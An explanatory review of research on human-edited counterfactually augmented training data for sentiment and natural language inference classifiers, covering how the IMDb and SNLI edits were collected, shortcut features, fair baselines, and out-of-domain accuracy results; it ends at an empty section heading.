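# Human-edited counterfactual training data in language tasks: the evidence on generalization

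## What counterfactual editing is and how its benefit is measured

Counterfactual editing is a way to make training data for programs that classify text. A person takes a text that already has a label, such as a film review marked negative, and changes as little as possible to make a different label apply. Researchers then train a classifier on the original and edited texts together. The combined set is called counterfactually augmented data, or CAD. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) introduced the method for film reviews and pairs of sentences in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*. They hoped that classifiers trained this way would perform better on text from other sources. Researchers still disagree about whether they do, and part of the disagreement is about what to compare them with.

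### Text classifiers and their shortcuts

A text classifier assigns each text one label from a fixed list. In supervised learning nobody writes the rules for doing this. Developers collect examples that people have labelled, and a training procedure adjusts the classifier's numerical weights until its outputs match those labels as often as possible. The developers then measure accuracy on a test set, usually a portion of the labelled examples that they held back. Four kinds of classifier recur in the studies of CAD:

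- A bag-of-words classifier gives every word a weight and ignores word order.
- A BiLSTM is a neural network that reads a text in both directions and, in these studies, learns from the labelled examples almost alone.
- BERT is a pretrained model, meaning that its developers first trained it on large amounts of general text.
- RoBERTa is a close relative of BERT with more pretraining text behind it.

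Fine-tuning adapts a pretrained model to a task by continuing its training on labelled examples of that task. Pretraining gives the model a considerable advantage, as Kaushik and colleagues found when they trained two models on the same set of about 1,700 film reviews. A BiLSTM reached 79.3% accuracy, while the pretrained BERT reached 87.4%.

This procedure does not distinguish words that express the label from words that only occur alongside it. When Kaushik and colleagues trained a bag-of-words classifier on IMDb film reviews, "horror" was among the words with the strongest negative weights and "romantic" was among the positive ones, though both words name genres. If horror films get worse reviews in the dataset, the negative weight improves accuracy there, but it can mislead the classifier about an excellent horror film, and film genre is irrelevant to reviews of products such as kettles.

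Shortcuts also exist in natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails a second (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither, which is labelled "neutral". The best-known dataset, SNLI, has about 570,000 pairs. Crowdworkers, people paid per small online task, read a description of a scene and wrote one hypothesis for each label. Many wrote contradictions by adding a negation, which is quick to do. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, counted 1,784 occurrences of "nobody is" in the SNLI training data, all in contradictions. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, tested a simple classifier that was given only the hypothesis. It labelled 67% of the SNLI test pairs correctly,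 against 34% for always guessing the most common label.

An ordinary test set will not expose this, because its examples come from the same workers following the same instructions, so the shortcut works there too (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020, *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*). Collecting more data in the same way does not help much, because examples on which the shortcut fails stay rare. In the version of MNLI, a later inference dataset with more varied premises, that *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) describes, only 1,521 of 206,175 training examples (under 1%) are entailments containing a negation word. Pretraining reduces the problem but does not remove it. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) took ten surface patterns associated with particular labels in MNLI and had a language model rewrite examples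 to remove the pattern while keeping the right label the same. The rewriting shifted the predictions of a fine-tuned BERT for nine of the ten patterns and those of RoBERTa for six.

The literature distinguishes between causal and spurious features. A causal feature is a part of the text that bears on the label wherever the text comes from, such as "awful" in a review. A spurious feature, such as "horror", predicts the label in one dataset without bearing on it. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, make much the same distinction but use "robust" instead of "causal". They define a robust feature as one whose relation to the label stays the same when the data change, whereas a spurious feature's relation to the label may change.

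Negation is hard to classify as either a spurious or a genuine feature. Adding "not" to a sentence often changes the right label, but the word alone never determines what that label is. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) treats "not" as causally connected to the label, unlike words that are only correlated with it. *Competency Problems* (2021) is stricter and counts any correlation between a single word and a label as spurious, because meaning depends on how words combine. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) shows that the statistical and causal senses of "spurious" differ, since a word can carry information about the label without affecting it, or affect the label while carrying no information on its own. Experiments on CAD mostly avoid the question by using an out-of-domain test, in which researchers train a classifier on data from one source and test it on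 data for the same task from another. A classifier that relies on features peculiar to the first source should lose accuracy on the second.

### The minimal edit

Kaushik and colleagues told their editors to make each text fit a new label, keep it coherent, and make no unnecessary changes. An edit that follows these instructions is a minimal edit. For example, one reviewer in their data described "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" and gave a rating of 3 stars out of 10. The editor changed "worst" to "wildest" and the 3 to an 8, which made the review positive without changing its subject.

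For inference, a worker could edit either the premise or the hypothesis. In one example, the premise "An elderly woman in a crowd pushing a wheelchair" entailed the hypothesis "There is an elderly woman in a crowd". The worker changed "woman" to "person" in the premise. The hypothesis may now be true or false, so the label changes from entailment to neutral.

Counterfactual editing is expected to help because it balances the labels of reviews containing words that editors leave in place. Suppose a dataset contains 100 reviews with the word "horror", 80 of them negative and 20 positive. An editor rewrites each review to reverse its label but keeps "horror", since the genre is not what makes a review negative. The edits add 80 positive and 20 negative reviews, so the combined set has 100 of each and "horror" no longer predicts the label. The starting proportion doesn't matter, because if a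 share *p* of the originals is negative, the share in the combined set is (*p* + (1 − *p*)) / 2, which is always one half. But editors delete a word like "worst" when they make a review positive and may insert it when they make one negative, so it remains associated with the negative label.

Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, make the same point about single pairs. Spurious features are identical in the original and the edited example, so a classifier that uses only those features must give both the same label and get one wrong. Training on both versions therefore always penalises relying on those features alone. Román Jaimes shows the cancellation in real inference data, though a language model, not people, made the edits. Each edit changed the premise, flipped the label and kept the hypothesis word for word. Phrases that had almost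 always appeared with one label then appeared with it exactly half the time.

In *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020) use a causal model to argue that counterfactual editing should also improve performance on new text. In their model, editors intervene on the causal features and so break the association between the label and all other features. They give the example that "excellent" and "awful" mean the same in a toaster review as in a film review, whereas film genres have no counterpart in toaster reviews. A classifier that relies on evaluative words rather than genre should therefore do better on new kinds of text. The argument assumes that editors leave spurious features alone and introduce no new ones. Feder and colleagues doubt that this always holds, because an annotator who has to rewrite a sentence without negation may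 fall into some other habit of phrasing, which a classifier can also learn.

### What to compare an edited training set with

Suppose a team has 1,000 original examples and pays for one edit of each. It trains one classifier on the originals and another on all 2,000 examples, then tests both on out-of-domain data. For comparison, it also trains classifiers on larger sets of new, unedited examples. The accuracies below are invented.

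| Training set | Number of examples | Out-of-domain accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 originals | 1,000 | 70% |
| 1,500 originals | 1,500 | 73% |
| 2,000 originals | 2,000 | 75% |
| 1,000 originals and 1,000 edits | 2,000 | 74% |

If the team reports only the first and last rows, the edits raise accuracy by four points and the method looks successful. This is an additive comparison, which keeps the original examples fixed and adds the edits to them. But the classifier trained with the edits also had twice as much data, and more data of almost any kind tends to help. A size-matched comparison uses training sets with the same number of examples, as in the last two rows. Against this baseline, the same classifier scores one point lower than the one trained on ordinary data.

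Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) found this pattern in real data in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*. RoBERTa did better on MNLI when trained on 8,300 original and edited pairs than when trained on the 1,700 originals alone, but no better than when trained on 8,300 unedited SNLI pairs. Researchers still use the additive comparison. For example, *Macro* (2026) compares a model fine-tuned on the original training data with models fine-tuned on that data plus counterfactuals generated by a language model.

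Matching the number of examples does not control for cost. An edit may be quicker to produce than a new example, so the same budget may buy more edits. A cost-matched comparison uses two training sets that cost the same, even if they differ in size. *More Bang for Your Buck* (Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal, 2020) sets up this comparison with a cost ratio *r*, the price of an edit divided by the price of a new example. If a new example costs one unit, a group of one original and *c* − 1 edits of it costs 1 + (*c* − 1)*r*, and a budget *b* buys *b* / (1 + (*c* − 1)*r*) groups.

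In the invented case each original has one edit, so the augmented set costs 1,000 + 1,000*r* units. At *r* = 0.5 the same money buys 1,500 fresh examples, which give 73% accuracy, compared with 74% for the augmented set. At *r* = 1 it buys 2,000 fresh examples, which give higher accuracy than the augmented set. If accuracy rises evenly between those two points, the two options break even at 1,750 fresh examples, or *r* = 0.75, and the edits are worth buying only below that price.

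The right comparison depends on the choice a team faces. A team working in a language with few texts, or with a small stock of real user questions, may be unable to get more originals, in which case the additive comparison is the relevant one. A team with a budget and a choice of what to buy should match on cost. The size-matched comparison is mainly of scientific interest, because it isolates how much a model learns from an edited example relative to a new one. It coincides with the cost-matched comparison when edits and new examples cost the same.

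### The main test settings

Most of the evidence comes from a few pairings of a training source with an out-of-domain test:

- In sentiment analysis, researchers train on IMDb film reviews and test on Amazon product reviews, Yelp reviews of businesses, and Twitter posts.
- In natural language inference, they train on SNLI and test on MNLI, whose premises come from ten different sources of text.
- In question answering, they train on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about a passage, and test on the yes/no questions in MultiRC, another reading-comprehension dataset.

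These tests differ greatly in size. Huang and colleagues used about 20,000 MNLI examples. Khashabi and colleagues had only 260 suitable questions from MultiRC, so a difference of two or three points between classifiers could be due to chance.

Many studies also report accuracy on edited test examples. Gardner and colleagues recommend contrast sets, which experts create by editing existing test examples, usually so that the label changes, and which are not used for training. Contrast sets are good at detecting when a classifier ignores a decisive word. They are weaker evidence of how it performs on new kinds of text, because each edited example keeps most of the original wording. Accuracy on edits by the same crowdworkers who edited the training data is even weaker evidence, because the classifier was trained on examples that reflect that group's editing habits.

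### Candidate explanations for weak gains

Out-of-domain results for CAD have been mixed, and Joshi and He bring together most of the proposed explanations. One is that the edits are of too few types. An edit type is a class of edits with the same linguistic form, such as negating a sentence, inserting words or changing a number. If workers keep making the same few types of edit, a thousand edits may be little more varied than a few hundred, and the classifier is trained on a narrow range of the ways a label can change.

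A related explanation is that editors change only some of the causal features. Joshi and He give the example of a premise about a lady whose two children are eating pizza, with the hypothesis that the two children near her are eating something. An editor changes "eating" to "drinking", which turns entailment into contradiction. Changing "two" to "three" would also have produced a contradiction, but the editor left "two" unchanged, so it appears once under each label and, like "horror", does not help predict the label. A classifier trained only on such pairs cannot distinguish unedited causal features from spurious ones, and it may learn to ignore both.

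The remaining explanation is the price of an edit. Khashabi and colleagues expected editing a question to cost a fraction of what writing a new one costs. Huang and colleagues, citing earlier work on collecting inference data, assume that crowdworkers take about as long to edit an example as to write one. Then *r* is close to 1, and an edited example is worth buying only if it improves a classifier more than a new one would.

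## How crowdworkers edited film reviews and sentence pairs

Many later studies of CAD train models on the film reviews and sentence pairs that Kaushik and colleagues collected. How they recruited, instructed and checked editors therefore affects much of the evidence.

### Collecting the edits

The editors were workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that offers small paid tasks. Kaushik and colleagues admitted only US residents who had completed at least 500 tasks with an approval rate above 97%, and they ran pilots to set the pay and improve the instructions. In all, 713 people took part, and the final datasets contain edits by 518 of them.

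Each worker saw a film review, the new label the edited version had to fit, an editing box, and instructions that allowed only "a small number of changes". The reviews came from the training half of the IMDb dataset. Kaushik and colleagues dropped the longest fifth to keep the editing manageable, then drew 2,500 at random, half positive and half negative.

Two workers edited each review. The researchers read every edited version over four weeks and rejected about 2% because the sentiment had not changed or the text was spam. They approved neither version of 60 reviews, which left 2,440. They kept one edited version of each remaining review, chosen at random, and split the reviews into 1,707 for training, 245 for validation and 488 for testing. With the edited versions included, the training set has 3,414 examples.

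Each inference example has two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. Workers edited each sentence to fit the two labels the pair did not already have, so each pair received four edits. In one task, workers edited only the hypothesis, and in another, only the premise. For a neutral pair, one worker edited the hypothesis twice, once so that the premise entailed it and once so that the premise contradicted it. A worker on the other task edited the premise to produce the same two relations. Workers did not need to know the technical terms, since they assumed that the first sentence was true and made the second "definitely True", "definitely False" or "May be True".

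Three workers from a different group checked the label of each of these pairs. If all three agreed, their label was used, and otherwise the researchers decided. Kaushik and colleagues had drawn 2,500 pairs from SNLI, and they kept a pair only if all four of its edits were valid, which removed about 9% of the data. The training set has 1,666 originals and 6,664 edits, about 8,300 examples in total. *PairCFR* (2024), a later study of training on these data, reports 2,266 originals and 9,064 edits across the training, validation and test sets.

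Neither check tested whether the edits were minimal. Nguyen, Youssef and colleagues (2024) later measured the size of the edits in *LLMs for Generating and Evaluating Counterfactuals*, by counting the words the workers inserted, deleted or replaced and dividing by the length of the original. The result was 0.14 for reviews (about one word in seven), 0.17 for premises and 0.19 for hypotheses. Researchers who edited the same reviews for a contrast set changed slightly more (0.16), so the crowdworkers appear to have been no less careful about keeping their edits small.

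### What the editors changed

Kaushik and colleagues identified eight common kinds of edit in the reviews:

| Kind of edit | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| Recasting a fact as a hope | "is fantastic" | "is supposed to be fantastic" |
| Suggesting sarcasm | a deep and realistic view | a "deep" and "realistic" (who are they kidding?) view |
| Inserting a modifier | Atlantis' landscape | Atlantis' predictable landscape |
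| Replacing a modifier | highly fascinating | highly expected |
| Inserting a phrase | hardly any action | hardly any action (or reason to continue watching past 10 minutes) |
| Weakening with a qualifier | more and more intriguing | only slightly more intriguing |
| Taking a different perspective | not all of the story makes full sense | some of the story makes sense |
| Changing the rating | 3 stars out of 10 | 8 stars out of 10 |

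Several of these edits leave the original sentiment word in place. The first keeps "fantastic" but undercuts it with "supposed to be", an effect that a bag-of-words classifier has no good way to represent. The list gives no frequencies, so it shows that these kinds of edit occurred but gives little information about how varied the data are overall. Simple replacement was probably common. When editors made a negative review positive, the words they removed most often included "bad", "worst" and "waste", and the words they inserted most often included "great", "good" and "best".

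The inference edits are harder to reduce to word swaps. Kaushik and colleagues list seven kinds of edits to hypotheses and seven to premises, with some overlap. One premise describes an older man with glasses, and the original hypothesis, "The man has no glasses", contradicts it. Changing the hypothesis to "The man wears glasses" removed the negation and produced entailment. Changing it to "The man wears bifocals" added a detail the premise leaves open, which made the pair neutral. Other editors changed a place (from "indoors" to a soccer field, for a group of students), changed a number, or added a relationship, so that a woman talking to another woman became a woman talking to a family member.

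Editors of premises mostly added, removed or replaced evidence. One premise described a man standing on a river bank, and the hypothesis was that he is fishing. The editor wrote that he had "only a camera", which made the hypothesis false. Another editor removed the mention of the pocket in which a girl was carrying a tennis ball, which left the ball's location open. A third changed a grill to a chair, so it no longer followed that the man beside it was outside. That edit works only if the reader knows that people usually grill outdoors. Some edited premises were rather strained. To guarantee that a woman on a bicycle was tall, one worker wrote that she was in a competition "for people above 7 ft".

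This difference between the two tasks does not seem to be limited to crowdworkers. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had ten language models make minimal edits that would change the models' own classifications. The models could often do this for film reviews by swapping sentiment words, whereas inference pairs often needed changes to entities, actions or relations.

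Editing a hypothesis also resembles the original SNLI writing task, and editors showed some of the same habits as the original writers. When editors turned a hypothesis into a contradiction, "no" was among the ten words they inserted most often, which supports the doubt Feder and colleagues raised about editors' habits of phrasing.

### How far two editors agreed

Two people edited each review, and Kaushik and colleagues compared where the two made changes. They marked every position where an editor had replaced or inserted something and calculated the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of positions both editors changed divided by the number at least one of them changed. The average was 25.5%. For two editors who each changed ten positions, that means about four in common, since 4 out of 16 is 25%.

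Agreement fell steadily as reviews got longer, from 41.6% for reviews of up to 50 tokens (roughly, words and punctuation marks) to 26.3% for those of 101 to 150 tokens and 16.2% for the longest group, at just over 300 tokens.

These figures are low but well above chance. If two editors each changed 14% of the positions at random, the expected overlap would be about 0.14² / (2 × 0.14 − 0.14²), or 7.5%. So editors tended to pick the same passages. They may still have written different things there, because the measure compares positions, not wording. If one editor replaced "dull" with "gripping" and another replaced it with "funny", they would count as agreeing.

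The editors probably disagreed in part because there are many ways to reverse a review's verdict. A long review usually gives several reasons for its verdict, and one editor may reverse the remarks about the acting while another adds sarcasm to the plot summary. Needless changes would also lower the agreement, but nobody checked for them, so it is hard to say how much of the disagreement they explain.

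If there are many ways to flip a review's sentiment, one edit per review records only one of them. A second editor would have changed some evaluative words that the first left in place. Joshi and He raised this concern about unedited causal features. The problem is less serious across a whole dataset than in a single pair, because a word left in place in one review may be changed in another.

In one experiment, Kaushik and colleagues deleted every passage that the editor had changed from the original training reviews, trained classifiers on the remaining text, and tested them on intact original reviews. A BiLSTM reached 60.2% accuracy, compared with 79.3% when trained on the full text, and BERT reached 49.2%, no better than guessing. This suggests that one editor's changes covered most of what the classifiers could use, even though another editor would have changed partly different passages.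 The result may exaggerate this, since a classifier trained only on reviews with missing passages could do badly on complete ones for that reason alone.

### Accuracy on original and edited text

Kaushik and colleagues then trained classifiers on different mixtures of original and edited reviews and tested them on the 488 held-out originals and their edited versions. The table gives accuracy in percent for the BiLSTM and BERT.

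| Training reviews | BiLSTM, originals | BiLSTM, edits | BERT, originals | BERT, edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 originals | 79.3 | 55.7 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,700 edits | 62.5 | 89.1 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| 1,700 originals and 1,700 edits | 81.5 | 92.0 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| 3,400 originals | 80.4 | 59.6 | 90.2 | 86.1 |
| 19,000 originals | 86.3 | 68.0 | 93.2 | 88.3 |
| 19,000 originals and 1,700 edits | 88.7 | 79.5 | 93.2 | 93.9 |

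The BiLSTM trained on original reviews does little better than chance on edited ones. Training on edited reviews and testing on originals is nearly as bad, so edited reviews alone are no cleaner as training data. This follows from the balancing argument, because "horror" appears mostly in positive reviews among the edits, and a classifier trained only on them learns the opposite shortcut from one trained on the originals.

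BERT loses 5.2 points of accuracy on the edited reviews, while the BiLSTM loses 23.6. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that BERT's pretraining exposed it to text in which the spurious patterns did not hold. BERT therefore had much less to gain from the edits than the BiLSTM did, and it may have gained nothing on original reviews. With training sets of the same size, BERT scores 88.5% on original reviews after training on both originals and edits, and 90.2% after training on 3,400 originals. The difference is about eight reviews out of 488, which could be chance. On edited reviews, BERT scores nine points higher with the mixed training set.

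For inference, where the researchers fine-tuned BERT, the drop is much larger:

| Training pairs | Originals | Edited premises | Edited hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,670 originals | 72.2 | 39.7 | 59.5 |
| 3,300 edited premises | 50.6 | 66.3 | 50.1 |
| 3,300 edited hypotheses | 71.9 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| 8,300 originals and edits | 73.5 | 64.6 | 69.6 |
| 8,300 originals | 77.8 | 44.6 | 66.1 |
| 500,000 originals | 90.4 | 54.3 | 74.3 |

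A classifier trained on 1,670 original pairs does little better on the edited premises than always guessing the most common label, which would score 34.6%. This is probably because the hypothesis stays the same while the label changes, so a classifier that relies on the hypothesis alone cannot get both versions right. Training on the same number of edited pairs instead raises accuracy on edited premises by 20 points, and even training on 500,000 originals gives lower accuracy than that.

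The benefit is smaller on edited hypotheses, where the mixed training set is only 3.5 points ahead of the size-matched originals and the full SNLI training set beats it. On original pairs, the mixed set is 4.3 points behind. The large benefit therefore appears only on the test in which the premise changes and the hypothesis does not. Nguyen and colleagues found a similar pattern when they repeated the additive comparison. Adding the crowdworkers' edits raised accuracy from 43.6% to 63.4% on edited premises and from 59.8% to 70.5% on edited hypotheses.

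### Test edits from the same pool of workers

The same pool of workers produced the edited training and test examples, and their edits leave traces that a classifier could learn. When Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT to tell original reviews from edited ones, it was right 77.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On inference pairs, its accuracy was within about three percentage points of what always answering "edited" would give.

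Habits of this kind can inflate test scores considerably. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) showed this for other datasets in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, where they tested BERT on examples by writers whose work was absent from the training data. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions written by 84 workers, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random split of the same size for all five groups of writers they tried. On MNLI, which had 380 writers and far more data, the change ranged from a 4.6-point loss to a 2.5-point gain. They recommend using different people for the training and test sets. The CAD collection had 518 editors for about 11,500 edits, so no single person's style is likely to dominate it, but editors who follow the same instructions may share habits.

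Gardner and colleagues had researchers write new edits of the same 488 test film reviews, and these expert edits seem to be harder for BERT than the crowdworkers' edits. In a set-up copied from Kaushik and colleagues, BERT scored 93.8% on the originals and 84.2% on the expert edits. Kaushik and colleagues' own BERT, trained on 19,000 original reviews, had scored 88.3% on the crowdworkers' edits. People who had not written the expert edits labelled a sample of them with 93.9% accuracy, so mistakes in the labels do not explain the drop.

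Nguyen and colleagues used both test sets to see whether training on the crowdworkers' edits helps with edits by other people. Adding those edits to the original training reviews raised accuracy from 91.7% to 95.9% on the crowdworkers' test edits and from 86.3% to 92.0% on the experts', so the benefit extends beyond one group's phrasing. But adding the edits also made the training set larger, and both test sets are edited versions of the same IMDb reviews.

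There is less evidence on generalization for inference than for sentiment. In their original paper, Kaushik and colleagues tested their sentiment classifiers out of domain, on Amazon, Yelp and Twitter data, but tested their inference classifiers only on SNLI pairs and edits of them. In their later paper on the causal model, they used MNLI only to measure the effect of replacing words in the training pairs with random ones. They did not train on edited pairs and test on MNLI.

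## Sentiment classifiers tested outside film reviews

The most favourable evidence for CAD on new kinds of text comes from sentiment analysis. In their original paper, Kaushik and colleagues tested their classifiers on text from Amazon, Twitter and Yelp, and training on edited reviews helped in nearly every case. Most other researchers who later repeated the comparison with the same edited reviews found smaller gains.

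### The first out-of-domain results

The Amazon reviews came from six categories: beauty, fashion, appliances, gift cards, magazines and software. The two training sets were matched in size, with one holding about 1,700 original film reviews plus their edited versions and the other holding 3,400 originals. Besides the BiLSTM and BERT, Kaushik and colleagues trained a support vector machine (SVM) and a naive Bayes classifier, both on bag-of-words features, and a network that uses ELMo, a pretrained model older than BERT. Each cell gives accuracy in percent, first after training on originals only and then after training on originals and edits.

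| Classifier | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 74.7 → 77.1 | 61.2 → 66.5 | 81.8 → 87.6 |
| Naive Bayes | 66.9 → 82.6 | 64.6 → 73.9 | 77.5 → 89.6 |
| ELMo | 79.1 → 78.4 | 69.5 → 70.0 | 82.0 → 87.2 |
| BiLSTM | 65.9 → 82.7 | 55.3 → 68.7 | 78.0 → 86.2 |
| BERT | 80.0 → 85.1 | 79.3 → 82.9 | 85.3 → 89.4 |

The edits raised accuracy in 14 of the 15 comparisons and lowered it by 0.7 points in the other, ELMo on Amazon. BERT gained 3.6 to 5.1 points. Naive Bayes and the BiLSTM each gained about 16 points on Amazon, where they nearly matched BERT.

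The causal argument predicts larger gains for weaker models. *CORE* (2022), a study of automatic editing that used the same reviews, notes that many sentences in a film review describe the plot or cast and convey no sentiment, and that the human editors changed only a few sentences per review. Without pretraining, a BiLSTM is more likely than BERT to treat words about plot and cast as signs of sentiment. But the SVM, which uses the same word counts as naive Bayes, gained only 2.4 points on Amazon, so the lack of pretraining can't be the whole explanation.

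Kaushik and colleagues give one accuracy per cell and no measure of how much it varies. Two training runs of a neural network on the same data can differ by a few points because of chance, for example in the order of the examples. The edits are unlikely to come out ahead 14 times out of 15 by chance alone, but the 15 comparisons are not independent, because every classifier learned from the same set of edits.

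### The rerun with balanced labels

The first test sets contained unequal numbers of positive and negative texts, which can distort a comparison between classifiers. Suppose one classifier gets 90% of positive reviews and 60% of negative reviews right, and another does the reverse. Both score 75% on a balanced test set. If four fifths of the reviews are positive, the first scores 84% and the second 66%, although neither is better at recognising sentiment overall.

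In their later paper, Kaushik and colleagues balanced the labels in all three test sets and repeated the comparison. They dropped ELMo and used a different BiLSTM with added self-attention, a mechanism that learns which words to weight most.

| Classifier | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 74.5 → 79.3 | 63.1 → 66.8 | 81.9 → 85.6 |
| Naive Bayes | 74.3 → 78.6 | 63.7 → 72.4 | 82.3 → 86.3 |
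| BiLSTM | 68.9 → 71.4 | 50.7 → 58.2 | 72.0 → 73.7 |
| BERT | 80.0 → 83.3 | 72.6 → 82.8 | 84.3 → 86.6 |

The edits now help in all 12 comparisons, but the size of the gain has changed considerably, and the most striking numbers in the first table are the least dependable. On Amazon, the gain for naive Bayes fell from 15.7 points to 4.3, partly because accuracy after training on originals alone rose by more than seven points. Naive Bayes has no random starting point, so the most likely causes are the new mix of test reviews and perhaps a different sample of originals. The BiLSTM's gain on Amazon fell from 16.8 points to 2.5, though the new design may be partly responsible.

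Between the two papers, BERT's gain from the edits shrank on Amazon and Yelp but grew on Twitter, from 3.6 points to 10.2. Its Twitter accuracy with edits barely changed (82.9% and 82.8%), but its accuracy with originals only dropped from 79.3% to 72.6%. That second baseline looks too low, because the later paper also reports 76.4% for BERT trained on just 1,700 originals, which would mean that doubling the data to 3,400 lowered accuracy by almost four points. Compared with the 1,700 originals, the edits add 6.4 points. The BiLSTM's accuracy drops even more, from 59.3% with 1,700 originals to 50.7%, close to guessing, with 3,400. With edits it reaches 58.2%, which is no improvement on the 1,700 originals.

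### Automatic rewriting in place of human editors

Kaushik and colleagues also tested whether a program could do the editors' job. Style transfer programs rewrite a sentence to change one attribute, such as its sentiment, while keeping the rest of the content. They used four of these programs, published between 2017 and 2020, to reverse the sentiment of the original reviews. They then trained classifiers on the original and rewritten reviews, again about 3,400 in all.

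Training on human edits gave higher accuracy than training on edits made by programs in all 48 comparisons (four programs, four classifiers and three test sets). For BERT, the margin over the best program was 4.9 points on Amazon, 3.5 on Twitter and 1.9 on Yelp.

Classifiers trained with the programs' edits also usually did worse than those trained on an equal number of original reviews. Kaushik and colleagues write that style transfer often beat this baseline, but their table shows an improvement in only 8 of 48 cases. Six of those are on Twitter, where the BERT and BiLSTM baselines are suspiciously low. On Amazon, the programs' edits gave worse results every time, and BERT lost 1.6 to 18.2 points.

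The rewriting was poor. The programs worked on one sentence at a time and cut off anything beyond 30 tokens, and the researchers joined the results into reviews. BERT trained on the rewritten reviews alone had an accuracy of 37.9% to 70.6% on ordinary film reviews, compared with 80.4% when trained on human edits. Two of the programs left BERT below 50%, worse than guessing, probably because many "reversed" reviews kept their old sentiment and so carried the wrong label. The experiment is good evidence that careful edits work better than careless ones, but it provides little evidence on whether the editor has to be a person, since language models can now rewrite text far better than these programs could.

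### Later reruns with repeated training

Two later studies trained each classifier many times, so the effect of the edits can be separated from chance variation between runs. Both compared training sets of equal size. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) reports averages over 30 runs of RoBERTa on reviews split into sentences. Each training set had 8,173 examples, and the augmented set included 2,203 human edits. *PairCFR* reports averages over ten runs on whole reviews for BERT, RoBERTa and Sentence-BERT, a relative of BERT trained to compare sentences.

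| Study and model | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| *NeuroCounterfactuals*, RoBERTa | 90.4 → 91.9 | 77.9 → 80.3 | 94.7 → 94.5 |
| *PairCFR*, BERT | 86.4 → 86.4 | 81.7 → 83.3 | 91.0 → 89.9 |
| *PairCFR*, RoBERTa | 87.1 → 88.5 | 81.4 → 83.4 | 94.0 → 92.2 |
| *PairCFR*, Sentence-BERT | 80.7 → 83.9 | 84.0 → 85.9 | 89.7 → 87.9 |

On Twitter, all four models gained about two points. On Amazon, three models gained between 1.4 and 3.3 points, and BERT gained nothing. On Yelp, none gained, and the three models in *PairCFR* lost between one and two points.

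The 30-run results are precise enough to trust. RoBERTa gained 2.4 points on Twitter, and its accuracy there had a standard deviation of about 1.7 points between runs, so the difference between the two averages is uncertain by only about 0.4 points. Single runs are much less reliable. In *PairCFR*, BERT's accuracy on Twitter after training with edits had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. If the runs in the original paper varied as much as those in *PairCFR*, chance could plausibly explain BERT's 3.6-point gain on Twitter, but not easily its 5.1-point gain on Amazon, where the *PairCFR* runs varied by less than one point.

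A better baseline may explain more of the change. In *PairCFR*, BERT reached 86.4% on Amazon and 91.0% on Yelp after training on original reviews alone. Both figures are higher than those Kaushik and colleagues reported for BERT after training with edited reviews. The two papers used different selections of test reviews, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but a classifier that already does this well has less to gain from edited data.

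The overall average in *PairCFR* slightly overstates the gain outside film reviews, because one of its four out-of-domain test sets, SST-2, consists of sentences from film reviews. Excluding SST-2 reduces BERT's average gain from 0.9 points to 0.2. The average gain without SST-2 is 0.5 points for RoBERTa and 1.1 for Sentence-BERT.

*PairCFR* suggests that Yelp is an exception because its reviews resemble those on IMDb. Kaushik and colleagues had made the similar point in their later paper that an association learned from book reviews may fail for kitchen appliances but still hold for audiobooks. If so, training on edits removes shortcuts that would have helped on Yelp. The results on ordinary IMDb reviews fit this explanation, since training on the edits lowered BERT's accuracy there by 2.0 points and RoBERTa's by 2.6.

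*PairCFR* includes a comparison of human edits with machine paraphrases as extra training data. The paraphrases, which are much cheaper to produce, were made by translating each original text into another language and back. The training procedure used with them also rewarded the model for representing texts with the same label similarly. RoBERTa averaged 89.3% over the four test sets with this method, compared with 87.7% for ordinary training with human edits. BERT did slightly better with human edits and ordinary training (86.3%, compared with 85.8%). Because the training procedure differed as well as the data, the result does not show that paraphrases are better examples than edits.

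Another rerun was more favourable to the edits. *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) added human edits to the 1,700 originals and averaged accuracy over Amazon, Yelp and SST-2. Accuracy rose from 62.8% to 70.6% for a BiLSTM, from 85.4% to 88.4% for BERT and from 90.3% to 91.6% for RoBERTa. The gains again shrank as the models got stronger. Adding the edits also enlarged the training set, but the edits generally still gave higher accuracy when the training sets were the same size.

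The same study examined RoBERTa's mistakes on SST-2, where the edits had lowered its accuracy by 0.9 points. After training with edits, RoBERTa more often misclassified positive sentences as negative, especially those with a complicated structure. One example begins "it's predictable, but it jumps through the expected hoops with style". RoBERTa trained on originals gave the positive label a probability of 99%, while RoBERTa trained with edits narrowly favored the negative label. The researchers suggest that minimal edits mostly change words and leave sentence structure alone, so the model learns to respond to "predictable" and gives too little weight to "but". They support this with only five selected sentences, so it remains a plausible guess.

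All of these reruns use the same edited IMDb reviews. They can show whether the gain depends on the model or on chance in training, but not whether editing book or restaurant reviews would help as much.

### A larger stock of originals and unpaired edits

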